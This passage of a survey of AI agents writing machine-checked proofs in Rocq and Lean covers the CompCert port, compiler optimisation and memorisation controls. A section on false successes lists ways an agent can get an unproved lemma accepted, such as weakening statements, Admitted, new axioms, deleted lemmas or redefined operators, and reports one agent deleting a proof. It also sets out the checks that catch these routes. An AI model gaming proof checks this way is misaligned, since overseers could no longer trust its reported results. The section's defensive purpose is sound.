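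A tool translated the verified functions into C++, and the finished interpreter passed 265 tests. A language model had written these tests too, so they are only a partial check. In a further 12 hours of automated testing with 98.2 million inputs, the interpreter never crashed or got stuck.

Fang and Xiong repeated the task with Dafny, a language that passes proof obligations to an automatic solver. The agent wrote 2,070 lines but didn't complete the verification in 30 minutes. The Dafny solver timed out without any explanation, while a failed Rocq tactic leaves a visible goal that the agent can work on. There was only one run for each language, so the result is weak evidence that Rocq suits agents better in general.

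### Porting CompCert to Lean

CompCert4Lean (November 2026) is the largest of these projects. One expert directed many agents in parallel, and between 11 August and 24 September they ported CompCert's verified core from Rocq to Lean. Wang and colleagues divided the work into stages:

1. Agents tested risky design choices on small examples.
2. They split CompCert into 166 units and translated the definitions and lemma statements, leaving most of the proofs for later.
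3. Other agents compared the translations with the Rocq originals and repaired the errors, which included over a thousand statements that had lost their content.
4. Agents worked on the proofs in parallel. Each agent received up to four obligations from the same file, and any that it failed to prove were later tried one at a time.
5. The expert guided agents through the remaining proofs.
6. Agents connected the result to CompCert's existing C parser and the system's assembler, and tested the complete compiler.

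Of the 4,908 obligations, 170 already had proofs when stage 4 began. The automatic process proved another 4,267 and left 471. The agents could have proved some of those, but the expert stopped the process while work was still waiting. Of the 471, 161 concerned basic integer arithmetic, which many other parts of CompCert depend on.

In the guided sessions, the expert chose files, allowed more time and started new sessions when old ones grew too long, while the agents found the proofs. Over the whole project, the expert sent 1,071 substantive messages, of which 951 organised the work, 117 reviewed or discussed technical points, and only three proposed a technical solution. The expert therefore helped mostly by managing the work. The newer model may also have helped. The team switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6-astra on 17 September, after most of the automatic stage, so the newer model was available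 for the guided sessions.

The logs, which are incomplete, record 83.5 billion tokens. About 94% of the input was text the models had already processed. Comparing and repairing the translations to make sure that the statements were right used 59% of the tokens, more than twice as many as proving them. The automatic proof stage used 27%, and the guided sessions used less than 1%.

Porting a proof is easier than discovering one because the agents could read a complete human proof of each lemma, so they didn't have to invent the helper lemmas or the invariants that connect one intermediate language to the next. They also knew that each original statement was true, so if they could disprove a translated statement, the translation had to be wrong. For example, agents proved that four obligations about floating-point conversions were false because the translated code turned 1.0 into the integer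 0. After they corrected the code, the obligations became provable. A counterexample to a newly invented lemma could have meant that the definition, the lemma or the whole approach was wrong.

The agents still couldn't translate the proofs line by line, because Lean has different tactics and libraries, and the two logics differ in places. For example, CompCert describes a program that runs forever by an infinite trace of events, but Lean doesn't support this kind of infinite data directly. The agents represented a trace as a function that gives the event at each position, and rebuilt the proofs that use traces. The Lean version is 391,963 lines long, while the corresponding Rocq files have 149,038.

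The Lean theorem applies to the Lean compiler, which no formal proof connects to the original. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the two compilers on 18,807 programs with optimisation on. The RTL code was identical after each of the nine stages they checked.

The port doesn't show how many of CompCert's lemmas an agent could prove in Rocq without seeing the human proofs. No study from 2026 appears to have tested an agent on all of them. The closest evidence is the random CoqStoq sample used by Zhou and colleagues, since CompCert supplies 59% of CoqStoq's test lemmas. At the prices they report, cost would not be a major obstacle to testing an agent on every CompCert lemma.

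### Improving the compiler in Lean and in Rocq

Wang and colleagues then asked whether agents could improve the compiler more easily in Lean. They gave GPT-6-astra 24 hours of working time with each version to make compiled programs run faster while preserving the correctness theorem. It produced 106 variants in Lean whose compiler and proofs all built successfully, compared with 40 in Rocq. On 29 small test programs, its best Lean variant reduced running time by 11.7% relative to the original CompCert, and its best Rocq variant reduced it by 2.3%.

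These percentages favour Lean slightly, because the Lean compiler already had some improvements before the test. The following table includes the starting points, two other models and ten larger workloads, for 39 workloads in total. Each number is the running time of the compiled programs relative to the original CompCert, so lower is better.

| Model | Rocq: start | Rocq: best version | Lean: start | Lean: best version |
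|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.895 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.968 | 0.940 |
| Kimi K3.1 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.004 | 0.979 |

GPT-6-astra improved on its own starting point by about 9% in Lean and 2% in Rocq. For the other two models, Lean's lead is too small to mean much. All three models started with the same Lean compiler, but its measured starting value ranged from 0.968 to 1.004, a wider spread than that lead.

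GPT-6-astra's result also has several possible explanations. Lean's language and libraries may have helped the agent, but so may the new project's file organisation or a lucky choice of what to try first. The result comes from a single run in each language, and some of the test inputs differed between the two. The Lean version also gave up more compilation speed for its gains, since compiling took 19% longer than at the start, compared with 5% in Rocq. The number of successful builds is an even less reliable measure, because many variants differ only in a setting and reuse the same proofs, so 106 builds don't represent 106 new proofs.

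In Lean, GPT-6-astra added three optimisations without human help and proved them correct. One swaps neighbouring instructions that don't depend on each other. Its proof has to cover the moment when the original program has executed only the first instruction and the optimised program only the second, then show that the two programs agree again after the next step. The project contained no human proofs of these passes for the agent to port. In Rocq, the same model only adjusted existing optimisations.

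## False successes and memorised proofs

A coding agent can edit the file that Rocq checks, so it can get the file accepted without proving the lemma it was given. The model's training data may also include the human-written proof. Either problem would inflate the 2026 success rates.

### How an unproved lemma can pass

The kernel checks each finished proof against the statement in the file, which may no longer be the statement the agent received. Suppose an agent has to prove n + 0 = n. Rocq would also compile the file after any of these changes:

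| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| An easier statement | `forall n : nat, 0 + n = n`, which follows by computation |
| No proof | The script ends with `Admitted` instead of `Qed` |
| A new axiom | `Axiom helper : forall n : nat, n + 0 = n`, which the proof then applies |
| No lemma | The agent deletes the lemma, and nothing later in the project uses it |
| A different definition | A new `+` that works by recursion on its second argument, so that n + 0 = n follows by computation |

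A changed definition is the hardest of these to spot because the lemma's text stays the same. A new import can have the same effect if it changes the meaning of `+`.

Such changes don't require intent to deceive. In Paraskevopoulou's compiler project, one file compiled only because the agent had deleted the proof. Kan and colleagues conclude that a sound proof checker is necessary but not sufficient once an agent can rewrite files freely. Systems that give the model less freedom need fewer checks. In ProofCoder, for example, the model can edit only the tactics of one proof, so Afonso and colleagues mainly had to bar commands such as `admit` and `shelve`, which set a goal aside.

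### The acceptance checks of RAIN and Aria

Zhou and colleagues ignore the agent's final message and examine the repository it leaves behind. Their program accepts a proof only if it passes four checks:

1. Rocq checks the project. This catches wrong proofs and scripts that reach `Qed` with goals still open.
2. The program compares the target statement with a copy it saved before the run. This catches an agent that has proved an easier theorem.
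3. It scans the target file for `Admitted` and `Abort`, ignoring comments and strings. Rocq reports no error for either command, although both leave the lemma unproved.
4. It looks for axioms and similar declarations anywhere in the repository that weren't there before. This catches an agent that has assumed what it should prove, even if it did so in another file.

Aria runs some of its checks before an edit takes effect, so a forbidden change never reaches the file:

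- It blocks edits that add `admit`, `Admitted` or an axiom.
- It blocks new imports, which could change the meaning of a name.
- It blocks shell commands that delete files or build the project. The reason is practical, since a badly chosen build command can leave outdated compiled files that make every later attempt fail.

After each turn, Aria runs Rocq on the edited file and confirms that no target lemma has disappeared or changed. A further check enforces Iris's style conventions. A separate agent may rewrite an accepted proof to make it more readable, and Rocq checks every rewrite.

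Neither paper describes checking whether the agent changed an existing definition. The risk is limited because such a change would often break other proofs, and RAIN's editing tool replaces only the target proof. The general agents in the same comparison could edit more freely.

*ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) checks whether its agent has changed any definitions. The agent proves lemmas about real-time scheduling with the Rocq library Prosa. After each run, a separate process parses the original and edited files and compares their syntax trees. The only difference it allows outside the proof is an import from one of two trusted libraries at the top of the file. Inside the proof, it allows only commands that advance the proof or query Rocq. The agent can read the libraries but can't modify them.

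Searching the text for forbidden words can miss an assumption that enters indirectly. Ryan and colleagues therefore also use Rocq's command `Print Assumptions`, which lists every axiom and unproved lemma a theorem depends on, wherever they are declared. This check needs a list of permitted axioms, because CompCert, for example, legitimately assumes four. Ryan and colleagues then run the separate checker `coqchk` and repeat the verification in a fresh container. All 21 proofs that had passed the first time passed again.

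Strict rules can also reject valid proofs. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* forbids new imports, which blocks proofs that need to import useful tactics such as `lia`. With these tactics loaded in advance, the agents gained 99 successes and lost 5 in 488 attempts at competition problems. Part of the gain may come from having the tactics available from the start.

### Statements with the wrong meaning

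All these checks rely on the original statement being right. This is reasonable in proof regeneration, where experts wrote the statements long ago. In a port or a new project, agents write the statements too, and a valid proof doesn't show that a statement means what its readers think it means.

In the first audit of the port of CompCert to Lean, Wang and colleagues found that 1,091 translated statements had become just `True`, a proposition provable in one step. The project had still built successfully, partly because the file that should have imported the whole project imported none of the translated modules. But a correct build would not have exposed the empty statements either, because `True` is a legitimate statement with a valid proof. The reviewing agents found the problem by comparing the translations with the Rocq source.

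A later error had the opposite effect. A theorem about floating-point formats states that any number in canonical form below 2^emax passes the format's bounds test, where emax is the format's maximum exponent. The Rocq original assumes that the precision is positive and smaller than emax. Both assumptions were stated outside the theorem, and Lean left them out because the translated statement didn't mention them.

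Agents disproved the shortened statement using a format with prec = 2 and emax = 1. The number 1 · 2^0 is below 2^1, so it should pass the test, but its exponent is 0 and the test requires an exponent of at most emax − prec = −1. The original theorem excludes this format because its precision is larger than its maximum exponent. CompCert's `load_store_same` would likewise become false without the hypothesis `STORE`, which is also stated outside the lemma.

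People are less likely to notice a statement that is too weak than one that is too strong, because the weak statement is easier to prove than the original and the proof goes through. When a statement is too strong because it has lost an assumption, the proof attempt fails and somebody investigates. A simple search could find a statement weakened all the way to `True`, but an unnecessary extra assumption is much less conspicuous.

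Tests of the finished compiler can't find every weak statement. Wang and colleagues note that the Lean definition of C might treat too many programs as undefined. The compiler would still produce the same code, so no test result would change. But the correctness theorem applies only to programs that can't go wrong, so it would cover fewer programs than CompCert's original theorem.

The remaining check is review, which takes a lot of work and is never quite complete. Over eleven broad rounds, the number of units with a critical finding peaked at 104 and fell to one, which a targeted recheck closed. In the last review of the list of proof obligations, 25 of the 166 units still had no accepted result, and the expert waived the remaining planned reviews. Lean has checked the port's main theorem, but the claim that this theorem matches the Rocq theorem rests on these reviews and on tests.

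### Proofs the models may have seen

CompCert, Iris and most CoqStoq projects were public long before the 2026 models appeared. Outsiders usually can't check whether a model was trained on them, because developers rarely publish training data. A model may be able to reproduce a proof script word for word, or it may have retained only that a lemma needs a certain induction. It may also have learned a project's definitions well without memorising any particular proof.

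Aria's sandbox stops the agent from looking up a deleted proof, but the model may still reproduce one from its training data. Kan and colleagues argue that Aria constructs its proofs, because its Iris proofs differ from the originals except in trivial one-line cases. If so, word-for-word recall can't explain the result. However, they don't measure how different the proofs are, and a model can reproduce the idea of a memorised proof in a different form.

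In the one pair of proofs printed in full, the human proof begins with `destruct ra_mix; split; try done`, which closes the routine goals and leaves two. Aria's first version also begins with `destruct ra_mix` and `split`, but then works through every goal separately. After Aria revises the style, its proof closely matches the human one in length and structure. The resemblance isn't evidence of memorisation, since `destruct` and `split` are natural first steps for anyone. Comparing scripts can therefore detect copying but can't show where an idea came from.

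The 72 lemmas from iris-lean, the unfinished Lean port of Iris, are a better test because they had no Lean proofs to memorise. Aria proved them all, but the Rocq versions were public, so the model could have remembered an argument from Rocq and expressed it in Lean. Aria's first attempt also succeeded more often on the Lean lemmas than on the Rocq ones. We would expect the reverse if it relied on memorised scripts, but the Lean lemmas are also smaller, which may explain the difference.

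### A project newer than the model

Zhou and colleagues tested for memorisation in Rocq using Parcas, a project that first appeared online on 29 May 2026. The DeepSeek model they used came out five weeks earlier, on 24 April. They drew 100 Parcas lemmas at random and gave each agent ten attempts per lemma. The table compares the results with those for the older CoqStoq projects, using the same model.

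| Agent | Trial success, CoqStoq | Trial success, Parcas | Pass@10, CoqStoq | Pass@10, Parcas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIN | 89.8% | 93.3% | 94% | 98% |
| Claude Code | 85.7% | 88.4% | 93% | 94% |
| OpenCode | 86.3% | 90.1% | 91% | 98% |

All six of the agents' success rates were slightly higher on Parcas than on CoqStoq. If most of their CoqStoq successes had come from memorised scripts, the rates should have fallen sharply. This is the strongest published evidence that agents can prove lemmas from a real Rocq project without having seen its proofs.

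This result doesn't rule out an effect from exposure to CoqStoq, because Parcas may be easier. RAIN could also read the source files of the libraries that Parcas uses in this experiment, but not in the others. Parcas is a separation logic, a system for reasoning about programs that use memory, and Iris is a well-known framework of the same kind, so the model may have known many similar proofs. Zhou and colleagues say that exposure to general proof patterns remains possible. Lemmas may also be older than their upload date, and an author may have reused some from older public work.

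### Other controls

Choosing test projects by date guards against memorised proofs only until newer models are trained. Thompson and colleagues and Kasibatla and colleagues both used projects that appeared after their models' training data ended. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested a much newer model on the 100 lemmas that Kasibatla and colleagues had taken from one of these projects, PnVRocqLib. By then the project had been public for at least a year and a half, so its date doesn't rule out memorisation in RAIN's success rate of over 95% on those lemmas.

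Kozyrev and colleagues tried to make old theorems harder to recognise by withholding each theorem's name and slightly altering the goal shown to the model, but the goal still contained other names from the project. They also observe that better retrieval changed the results considerably, which suggests that the model had not memorised every proof, though it may have memorised some. For future tests, they suggest starting from the proof state that a human proof reaches after k steps, since a larger k takes the goal further from the published theorem. A model that remembers the whole proof could still supply the remaining steps.

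Ryan and colleagues dealt with leaks through the prompt. When two test theorems come from the same file, the text before the later one may contain the human proof of the earlier one. They replaced such theorems until no prompt contained the proof of a test theorem. This removes one source of leaks but doesn't affect what the models read in training.

Generating new proof obligations is another way to avoid testing models on published proofs. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (2026) takes verified programs written for the tool Why3, makes their source more complicated and generates new obligations from it. Existing automatic provers fail on most of these, so there were no earlier proofs for a model to read. Even for the original programs, Why3 stores only the name of the prover that succeeded, not the proof. Such tests largely avoid memorised proofs, but they are weak evidence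 of how well a model proves lemmas that rest on a project's own definitions.

Alongside old lemmas, the ProsaBuddy study includes 24 new ones, which are scheduling results that Liu and colleagues translated into Rocq from five papers and a book. None was in the Prosa library, so the model couldn't have learned their proofs from there. Using GPT-5.4, ProsaBuddy proved 17 of them and the general agent OpenCode proved 3. Both agents had the published human proof of each result as a hint, so they had to formalise a known argument rather than find their own.

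For the old lemmas, Liu and colleagues selected from Prosa itself. The library often proves nearly the same lemma for several kinds of scheduler, so they gave the agents only the files needed to compile each lemma. OpenCode proved only four of the 20 lemmas with human proofs of up to 40 tactics. Prosa is public, so this result shows that a model can't necessarily reproduce a proof just because it has been online. However, Prosa is probably less familiar to models than CompCert or Iris, and each lemma had only one attempt.

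Researchers can also keep the test and use a model whose training data predates it. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of a Lean benchmark, first tried a model that probably predated the benchmark, but it was too weak for its failures to be informative. The audit then used GPT-5.1, whose stated training data ended before the benchmark's release. This approach can't work for CompCert, which is older than any capable language model.

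### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would use several unpublished projects with definitions that are new in substance. An unpublished library of ordinary facts about lists would rule out memorised scripts, but the model's training data would still cover the subject thoroughly. No Rocq study described here meets both conditions. Parcas is recent but belongs to a familiar field, and the 24 scheduling lemmas are new to Rocq but build on Prosa's public definitions.

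The test would also need to check whether the new lemmas are easier than the old ones. One way is to run a prover without a pretrained language model, such as Tactician, on both sets. Memorisation from pretraining can't affect such a prover, so a higher success rate on the new lemmas would suggest that they are easier. Zhou and colleagues report no such baseline for Parcas, so easier lemmas in Parcas could mask a small benefit from memorisation on CoqStoq.

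Training cutoff dates also need care. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a study of agents for ordinary programming, used a private set of tasks and recorded every model's training cutoff in advance. The latest was 31 January 2026, and the researchers added a 30-day safety margin. Before each run, they checked which model the provider was serving, because an unannounced switch to a newer one would have undermined the control. Asking a model for its own cutoff is unreliable, since a DeepSeek model gave three different dates. Even these precautions can't rule out undocumented training data.

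Running a commercial model on a private project sends the project's lemmas to the provider. Unless the provider agrees not to train on them, researchers can't safely use the same lemmas to test the provider's next model.

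## Why local definitions and long proofs make lemmas hard

Researchers have usually said that success rates were low in earlier years because project lemmas depend on definitions new to the prover and can need long proofs. Agents now prove most of these lemmas, so it is unclear whether project lemmas are still harder than textbook problems, and which of the old obstacles still cause failures.

### Competition problems and project lemmas

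miniF2F is a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions and textbooks. For *MiniF2F in Rocq* (2025), language models translated the statements into Rocq from an English description and existing versions in Lean and Isabelle. The translation may have made some of the problems harder to prove. The statements are about ordinary arithmetic and algebra, so a prover needs no project's definitions. The Putnam competition for undergraduates supplies much harder problems of the same kind.

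The results from 2026 give no sign that project lemmas are harder than these problems.

| Published in 2026 | Test | System | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | miniF2F in Rocq, 244 problems | Claude Opus 4.6 with only the Rocq compiler | 81% |
| March | Putnam 2025, 12 problems | A team of Opus 4.6 agents | 10 problems |
| July | Iris, RustBelt and RegLang, 4,792 lemmas | Aria with Opus 4.7, up to 30 retries | 100% |
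| September | miniF2F in Rocq, 244 problems | Four models with improved tools, five minutes per attempt | 48% to 88% |
| October | CoqStoq, 100 lemmas | Several agents with DeepSeek-v4-flash or GPT-5.4, 30 minutes per attempt | 86% to 95% of attempts |

The competition results come from *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* and *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, and the project results come from Kan and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues. Nobody appears to have run one system on both kinds of problem under the same limits, which matter a great deal. With only the compiler, Opus 4.8 proved 43% of the miniF2F problems in September, although the older Opus 4.6 had proved 81% in March. The September test stopped after five minutes and forbade new imports, which ruled out useful tactics such as `lia`. These conditions probably explain most of the 38-point difference, which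 is larger than most of the gaps between rates in the table.

The September study also has the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Three of its models proved 76% to 88% of the miniF2F problems and completed 50% to 70% of five small Rocq projects. But for the projects, the models had to write definitions and functions as well as proofs, so the lower rate may have little to do with proving.

Tools without a language model give clearer evidence that project lemmas used to be harder. Kan and colleagues put CoqHammer's success rate on Rocq's standard library at roughly 40%, but it proved only 7% of the CompCert theorems in the 2020 study of Proverbot9001. A handful of automatic tactics prove 52 or 53 of the 244 miniF2F problems, depending on the selection, while three such tactics proved 7 of 100 CoqStoq theorems in the pilot study by Ryan and colleagues. Versions and time limits differ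 in both comparisons, but the gaps are large and in the same direction. General automation can reason about numbers and logic, but it is less effective on statements about memory chunks.

The hardest competition problems are now much harder for agents than a typical project lemma. The Putnam run cost an estimated $1,760, or $176 per problem solved, and one of the proofs has 1,455 lines. An attempt at a CoqStoq lemma with GPT-5.4 costs about $0.52. A Putnam problem has a short statement in familiar terms, but the agent has to come up with an idea for the proof. Most CoqStoq lemmas have short human proofs and are difficult because the agent has to know what the project already contains and how to use it.

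### Using a definition after finding it

In an example from Afonso and colleagues, a prover found the definition it needed and still failed. The example is the proof obligation described earlier, about a loop that runs through an array of signed 32-bit integers. With shorter names and without the irrelevant hypotheses, the proof state is:

```
H_forall : forall i2, 0 < i2 -> i2 < i ->
             -2147483648 <= t (shift a i2) <= 2147483647
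H_val    : is_sint32 (t (shift a i))
H_le     : i1 <= i
Goal     : -2147483648 <= t (shift a i1) <= 2147483647
```

`t (shift a i)` is the array element at index i. `H_forall` covers all the indices below i, and `H_val` covers i itself.

AutoRocq correctly determined that i1 < i and i1 = i needed separate cases. In the case i1 = i, the goal becomes a pair of bounds on `t (shift a i)`. `H_val` states the same fact under the name `is_sint32`. Unfolding this name (replacing it with its definition) gives −2147483648 ≤ x < 2147483648. For integers, x < 2147483648 and x ≤ 2147483647 are equivalent, but Rocq doesn't treat them as the same formula, so the tactic `assumption`, which looks for a hypothesis identical to the goal, fails. `lia` could prove one bound from the other, but it doesn't unfold `is_sint32`.

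AutoRocq asked Rocq to print the definition of `is_sint32` and then never unfolded it. It rewrote the address expression and tried to prove that various terms were equal until it had used up its tokens. ProofCoder began worse, by applying `H_forall` to i1 without distinguishing the cases. Rocq returned the unproved condition i1 < i, and ProofCoder went back and added the case split. When `assumption` failed in the second case, ProofCoder also looked up the definition, noticed that the two upper bounds agree for integers, and finished with:

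```
unfold is_sint32 in H_val. lia.
```

AutoRocq had the definition of `is_sint32` in its input but missed that the hypothesis and the goal express the same fact in two forms, so better retrieval would not have helped. `is_sint32` is an easy case, since it belongs to Frama-C's general vocabulary and its definition fits on one line. A lemma about CompCert's memory involves a dozen such names. Unfolding all of them would add too many case distinctions to the goal, so the prover has to decide which to unfold and when.

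Language models could sometimes make this decision well even before agents. Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025), in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, gave five models one attempt at each theorem in two projects, with no feedback from Rocq. The first project, Verdi, is a framework for distributed systems and has 579 theorems. The second, hs-to-coq, translates Haskell programs into Rocq, and its theory of Haskell's base library has 187 theorems.

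One hs-to-coq theorem concerns two kinds of equality. Haskell's `==` is a test that returns true or false, while Rocq's `=` is a proposition. For some types, the project has a proof called `Eq_eq` that the two always agree. The theorem is that if they agree for types a and b, they also agree for pairs of an a and a b. The human proof splits into cases on the result of `==` and uses `Eq_eq` four times to convert between the two equalities. DeepSeek R1 applied a standard textbook technique to the project's local definition by splitting into cases on `Eq_eq` itself. This gives the test result and the matching fact about `=` together, so the proof needs no conversions. Only one earlier proof in the file uses this technique, and CoqHammer can't prove the theorem.

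### Missing premises

A prover can't apply a lemma it has no information about. According to Zhou and colleagues, missing premises were the most frequent problem in the failure analysis of PALM, the 2024 repair system, accounting for 58% of sampled failures. They therefore let PALM retrieve more lemmas when they reran it with a newer model. It still did much worse than RAIN, which runs its own searches of the project. RAIN also repairs its proofs differently, so the gap can't be attributed to search alone.

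Access to premises matters less for competition problems. A search command was among the first additions to the tools in *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*. The agents used it heavily on 60 competition-style problems, but over 120 attempts it led to four new successes and six new failures. By contrast, AutoRocq proved about a third fewer proof obligations from C programs when it couldn't query Rocq.

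Premises alone aren't enough, though. In one setting, Bayazıt and colleagues gave the model the statements of the definitions and lemmas used in the human proof. A real retriever could not do much better, because these were selected from the proof itself. On Verdi, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 6.6% to 20.2%. The model still failed to prove almost four fifths of the theorems, although it had only one attempt. Similarly, Kasibatla and colleagues found that giving Cobblestone the lemma names from the human proofs let it prove only a few more theorems.

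### What the rest of the file contributes

The same study shows how much a model gains from the text before a theorem. Bayazıt and colleagues varied two parts of the input: everything earlier in the same file (including proofs), and the statements from other files that the human proof depends on, with their notations. When they removed the earlier text, they moved any statements the proof needs from it into the dependencies, so the input still contained the relevant statements without the neighbouring proofs.

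| Project and input | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o4-mini | DeepSeek Prover V2 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hs-to-coq, both parts | 22.5% | 49.2% | 51.9% | 45.5% | 43.9% |
| hs-to-coq, dependencies only | 18.7% | 39.0% | 43.3% | 40.6% | 39.6% |
| hs-to-coq, same file only | 23.5% | 44.4% | 43.3% | 38.0% | 44.9% |
| hs-to-coq, neither | 16.6% | 25.7% | 27.8% | 31.0% | 25.7% |
| Verdi, both parts | 9.5% | 30.6% | 29.7% | 28.3% | 25.6% |
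| Verdi, dependencies only | 4.7% | 20.2% | 21.4% | 18.7% | 21.2% |
| Verdi, same file only | 9.8% | 29.4% | 30.6% | 27.5% | 24.2% |
| Verdi, neither | 2.9% | 6.6% | 7.8% | 7.3% | 6.9% |

On Verdi, providing only the earlier part of the file helps nearly as much as providing it with the dependencies. It also does better than the dependencies alone for every model, even though the dependencies include all the statements the human proof needs. The extra benefit must come from other material there, most likely the proofs, which show how the project's definitions behave and which tactics work on them. Thompson and colleagues likewise found that similar proofs helped Rango much more than lemma statements did. Kan and colleagues saw in Aria's logs that the agent often looks for a similar lemma first and adapts its proof.

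Without either part, the models proved about a quarter of the hs-to-coq theorems but only 7% or so of Verdi's (the weakest model did worse on both). Many hs-to-coq theorems are about familiar things under local names. For example, one theorem is that the type with a single element satisfies the laws of a monoid. The human proof unfolds a long list of local names before it starts. Two of the models proved the theorem without seeing a single definition, in one line:

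```
constructor; intros []; auto.
```

A language model can guess what a monoid is in any project. Verdi's theorems are about the possible steps of a particular network model, and their names are much less informative. Verdi's proofs also tend to be longer. Of the human proofs, 56% in Verdi use fewer than ten tactics, compared with 77% in hs-to-coq, so definitions alone don't explain the difference in success between the projects.

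For long proofs in hs-to-coq, adding the earlier text sometimes lowered the success rate, by up to 15 percentage points for one model. That drop was in the group with 15 to 19 tactics, which contains only about 13 theorems, so it amounts to two theorems. On Verdi, the earlier text raised GPT-4o's success rate by 22 points on the roughly 40 theorems with 20 to 24 tactics, more than for any other length. This suggests that neighbouring proofs help most when a proof follows a long local pattern. Some of the long proofs generated for Verdi were identical to the originals, so memorization may also have contributed.

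### Project tactics and proof style

Large projects develop their own tactics and sometimes their own logic. For example, the proofs of FSCQ, a verified file system, use a logic that also covers what happens when the computer crashes. Qin and colleagues tested language models on FSCQ in *Can Large Language Models Verify System Software?* (2025). Bayazıt and colleagues report that Qin's team conjectured that models have trouble finding the relevant lemmas when a prompt contains too many. Zhou and colleagues count the study among those showing that off-the-shelf models struggle with project-specific tactics and premises and with long proof scripts.

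A project's specialized logic is no longer an obstacle for the best agents. Iris has its own logic and tactics, and hammers are poorly suited to it, but Aria proved every lemma in Iris's four core modules.

Style may still matter in the proof of the four-colour theorem. In the runs that tested RAIN's feedback, it proved 95 of Zhou and colleagues' 100 CoqStoq lemmas within ten attempts, and all five failures came from the four-colour project. That project supplies 13% of the lemmas in CoqStoq's test set. If failures were equally likely in every project, the chance that all five would come from this one would be about 1 in 27,000. Something about the project is hard for RAIN or for its model, DeepSeek-v4-flash.

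Zhou and colleagues believe the cause is the project's compact style. It uses ssreflect, a set of tactics in which a few symbols do the work of several ordinary commands. Iris uses some of the same notation, and a proof printed by Kan and colleagues shows what it looks like:

```
by move=> /(_ 0i).
```

The line takes an assumption that holds for every index, applies it to index zero and closes the goal with the result. Aria's first version of the same step was longer and plainer:

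```
intros Hv; apply (Hv 0i).
```

Rocq accepts both styles, so an agent doesn't have to write in the local one, but it needs to read that style because the neighbouring proofs are its best source of examples.

Nobody has tested whether style explains the four-colour failures, and there is some evidence against it. RegLang is also written in ssreflect style, and Aria proved all of it, though with a stronger model. In *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, adding hints about ssreflect gained five successes and lost four on 35 lemmas from the Mathematical Components library, which the four-colour proof builds on. The test used a small model and ran it once per lemma, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Zhou and colleagues also mention the project's specialised ideas about graph colouring, which wouldn't become easier if the proofs were rewritten in plainer tactics.

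### Long proofs and compounding errors

Rocq proofs are long partly because they leave nothing out. Liu and colleagues note that a simple intuition often takes many explicit steps to express. If each step succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, and failed steps can't be corrected, a proof of n steps succeeds with probability sⁿ. With s = 0.98, the probability is 82% for 10 steps and 36% for 50.

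Rocq reports a rejected tactic at once, so the prover can try the step again. If each tactic has a 2% chance of being rejected and one rejection ends the proof, a 50-step proof succeeds about 36% of the time. If the prover gets a second attempt at each step, with the same chance of success, a step fails with probability 0.02² = 0.0004, and the proof succeeds 98% of the time.

Some mistakes produce no error. For example, Rocq accepts an induction whose hypothesis is too weak, and the proof gets stuck only later. The last column of the table assumes that Rocq accepts one wrong step in ten and that the prover never goes back to it.

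| Steps | No correction | One retry for each rejected tactic | The same, but Rocq accepts one mistake in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 99.6% | 98% |
| 30 | 55% | 99% | 93% |
| 50 | 36% | 98% | 89% |
| 200 | 2% | 92% | 62% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why feedback helps so much and why it isn't enough for very long proofs. A prover must also be able to revise an early decision that Rocq accepted, which agents can do because they can rewrite any part of the script.

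The restart test by Afonso and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. When ProofCoder had to restart after every error, it lost a larger share of its proofs on Verker, where its finished proofs average about 17 tactics, than on SV-COMP, where they average about 11. However, the two sets also differ in other ways.

The length of the human proof is also an unreliable guide to how long a proof has to be. One Verdi theorem states that a node that was never initialised can't be in the list of failed nodes. The human proof uses induction and has 29 tactics, but OpenAI's o4-mini proved the theorem with four, because the lemma just before it states the contrapositive, that every failed node was initialised.

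Language models fail more often on theorems with longer proofs, as GPT-4o did on the IMM theorems in 2024. Success rates drop similarly on theorems about seL4, an operating system kernel verified in Isabelle. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2026 prover that proved 77% of the theorems overall but only about 20% of the 393 whose human proofs exceed ten lines.

RAIN, a coding agent, still succeeds less often on lemmas with long human proofs. It succeeded in 95.7% of attempts on lemmas whose human proofs have at most 30 steps, and in 51.8% of attempts on those with longer proofs. The sample has only 11 lemmas in the longer group, but RAIN proved nine of them at least once in ten attempts, including all five with human proofs above 50 steps.

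| Human proof | Result in ten attempts | Lemmas | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 steps | Proved at least once | 86 | 852 of 860 (99%) |
| Up to 30 steps | Never proved | 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Over 30 steps | Proved at least once | 9 | 57 of 90 (63%) |
| Over 30 steps | Never proved | 2 | 0 of 20 |

The 11 long lemmas account for 53 of the 91 failures. Among the short lemmas, RAIN almost never fails except on three from the four-colour proof, none of which it ever proves. It proves nine of the 11 long lemmas in at least one attempt, but other attempts often fail, so length adds time and expense more than it prevents a proof. This conclusion is tentative because there are only 11 long lemmas, and the 95% Wilson interval for the proportion proved runs from 52% to 95%.

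The strength of the model matters most on long proofs. Kan and colleagues ran Aria on the 40 lemmas of one Iris file, first with Claude Opus 4.7 and then with the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. All 40 have short proofs, and both models proved every one. Opus proved 72.5% of them on the first attempt and Kimi 55%. Opus never needed more than three retries, while Kimi needed up to 24 and took about seven times as long overall. On lemmas elsewhere in Iris with proofs longer than about 50 lines, Kimi often failed even after 30 retries. Opus proved these lemmas, some with proofs over 200 lines long. Kan and colleagues don't say how many long lemmas they tried with Kimi, so the size of the gap is unknown.

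Longer proofs still take Opus more time. It spent an average of 706 seconds on each RustBelt lemma, about twice as long as on those in Iris or RegLang. Kan and colleagues attribute the difference to longer proofs, since the first-attempt success rate was only slightly lower for RustBelt than for the other two libraries.

### Stronger induction hypotheses and helper lemmas

Some lemmas are hard because nobody can prove them by induction in the form in which they are stated. The prover has to find a more general statement, prove that, and derive the original from it. A small example is a function that reverses a list by moving its elements one at a time onto a second list, `acc`:

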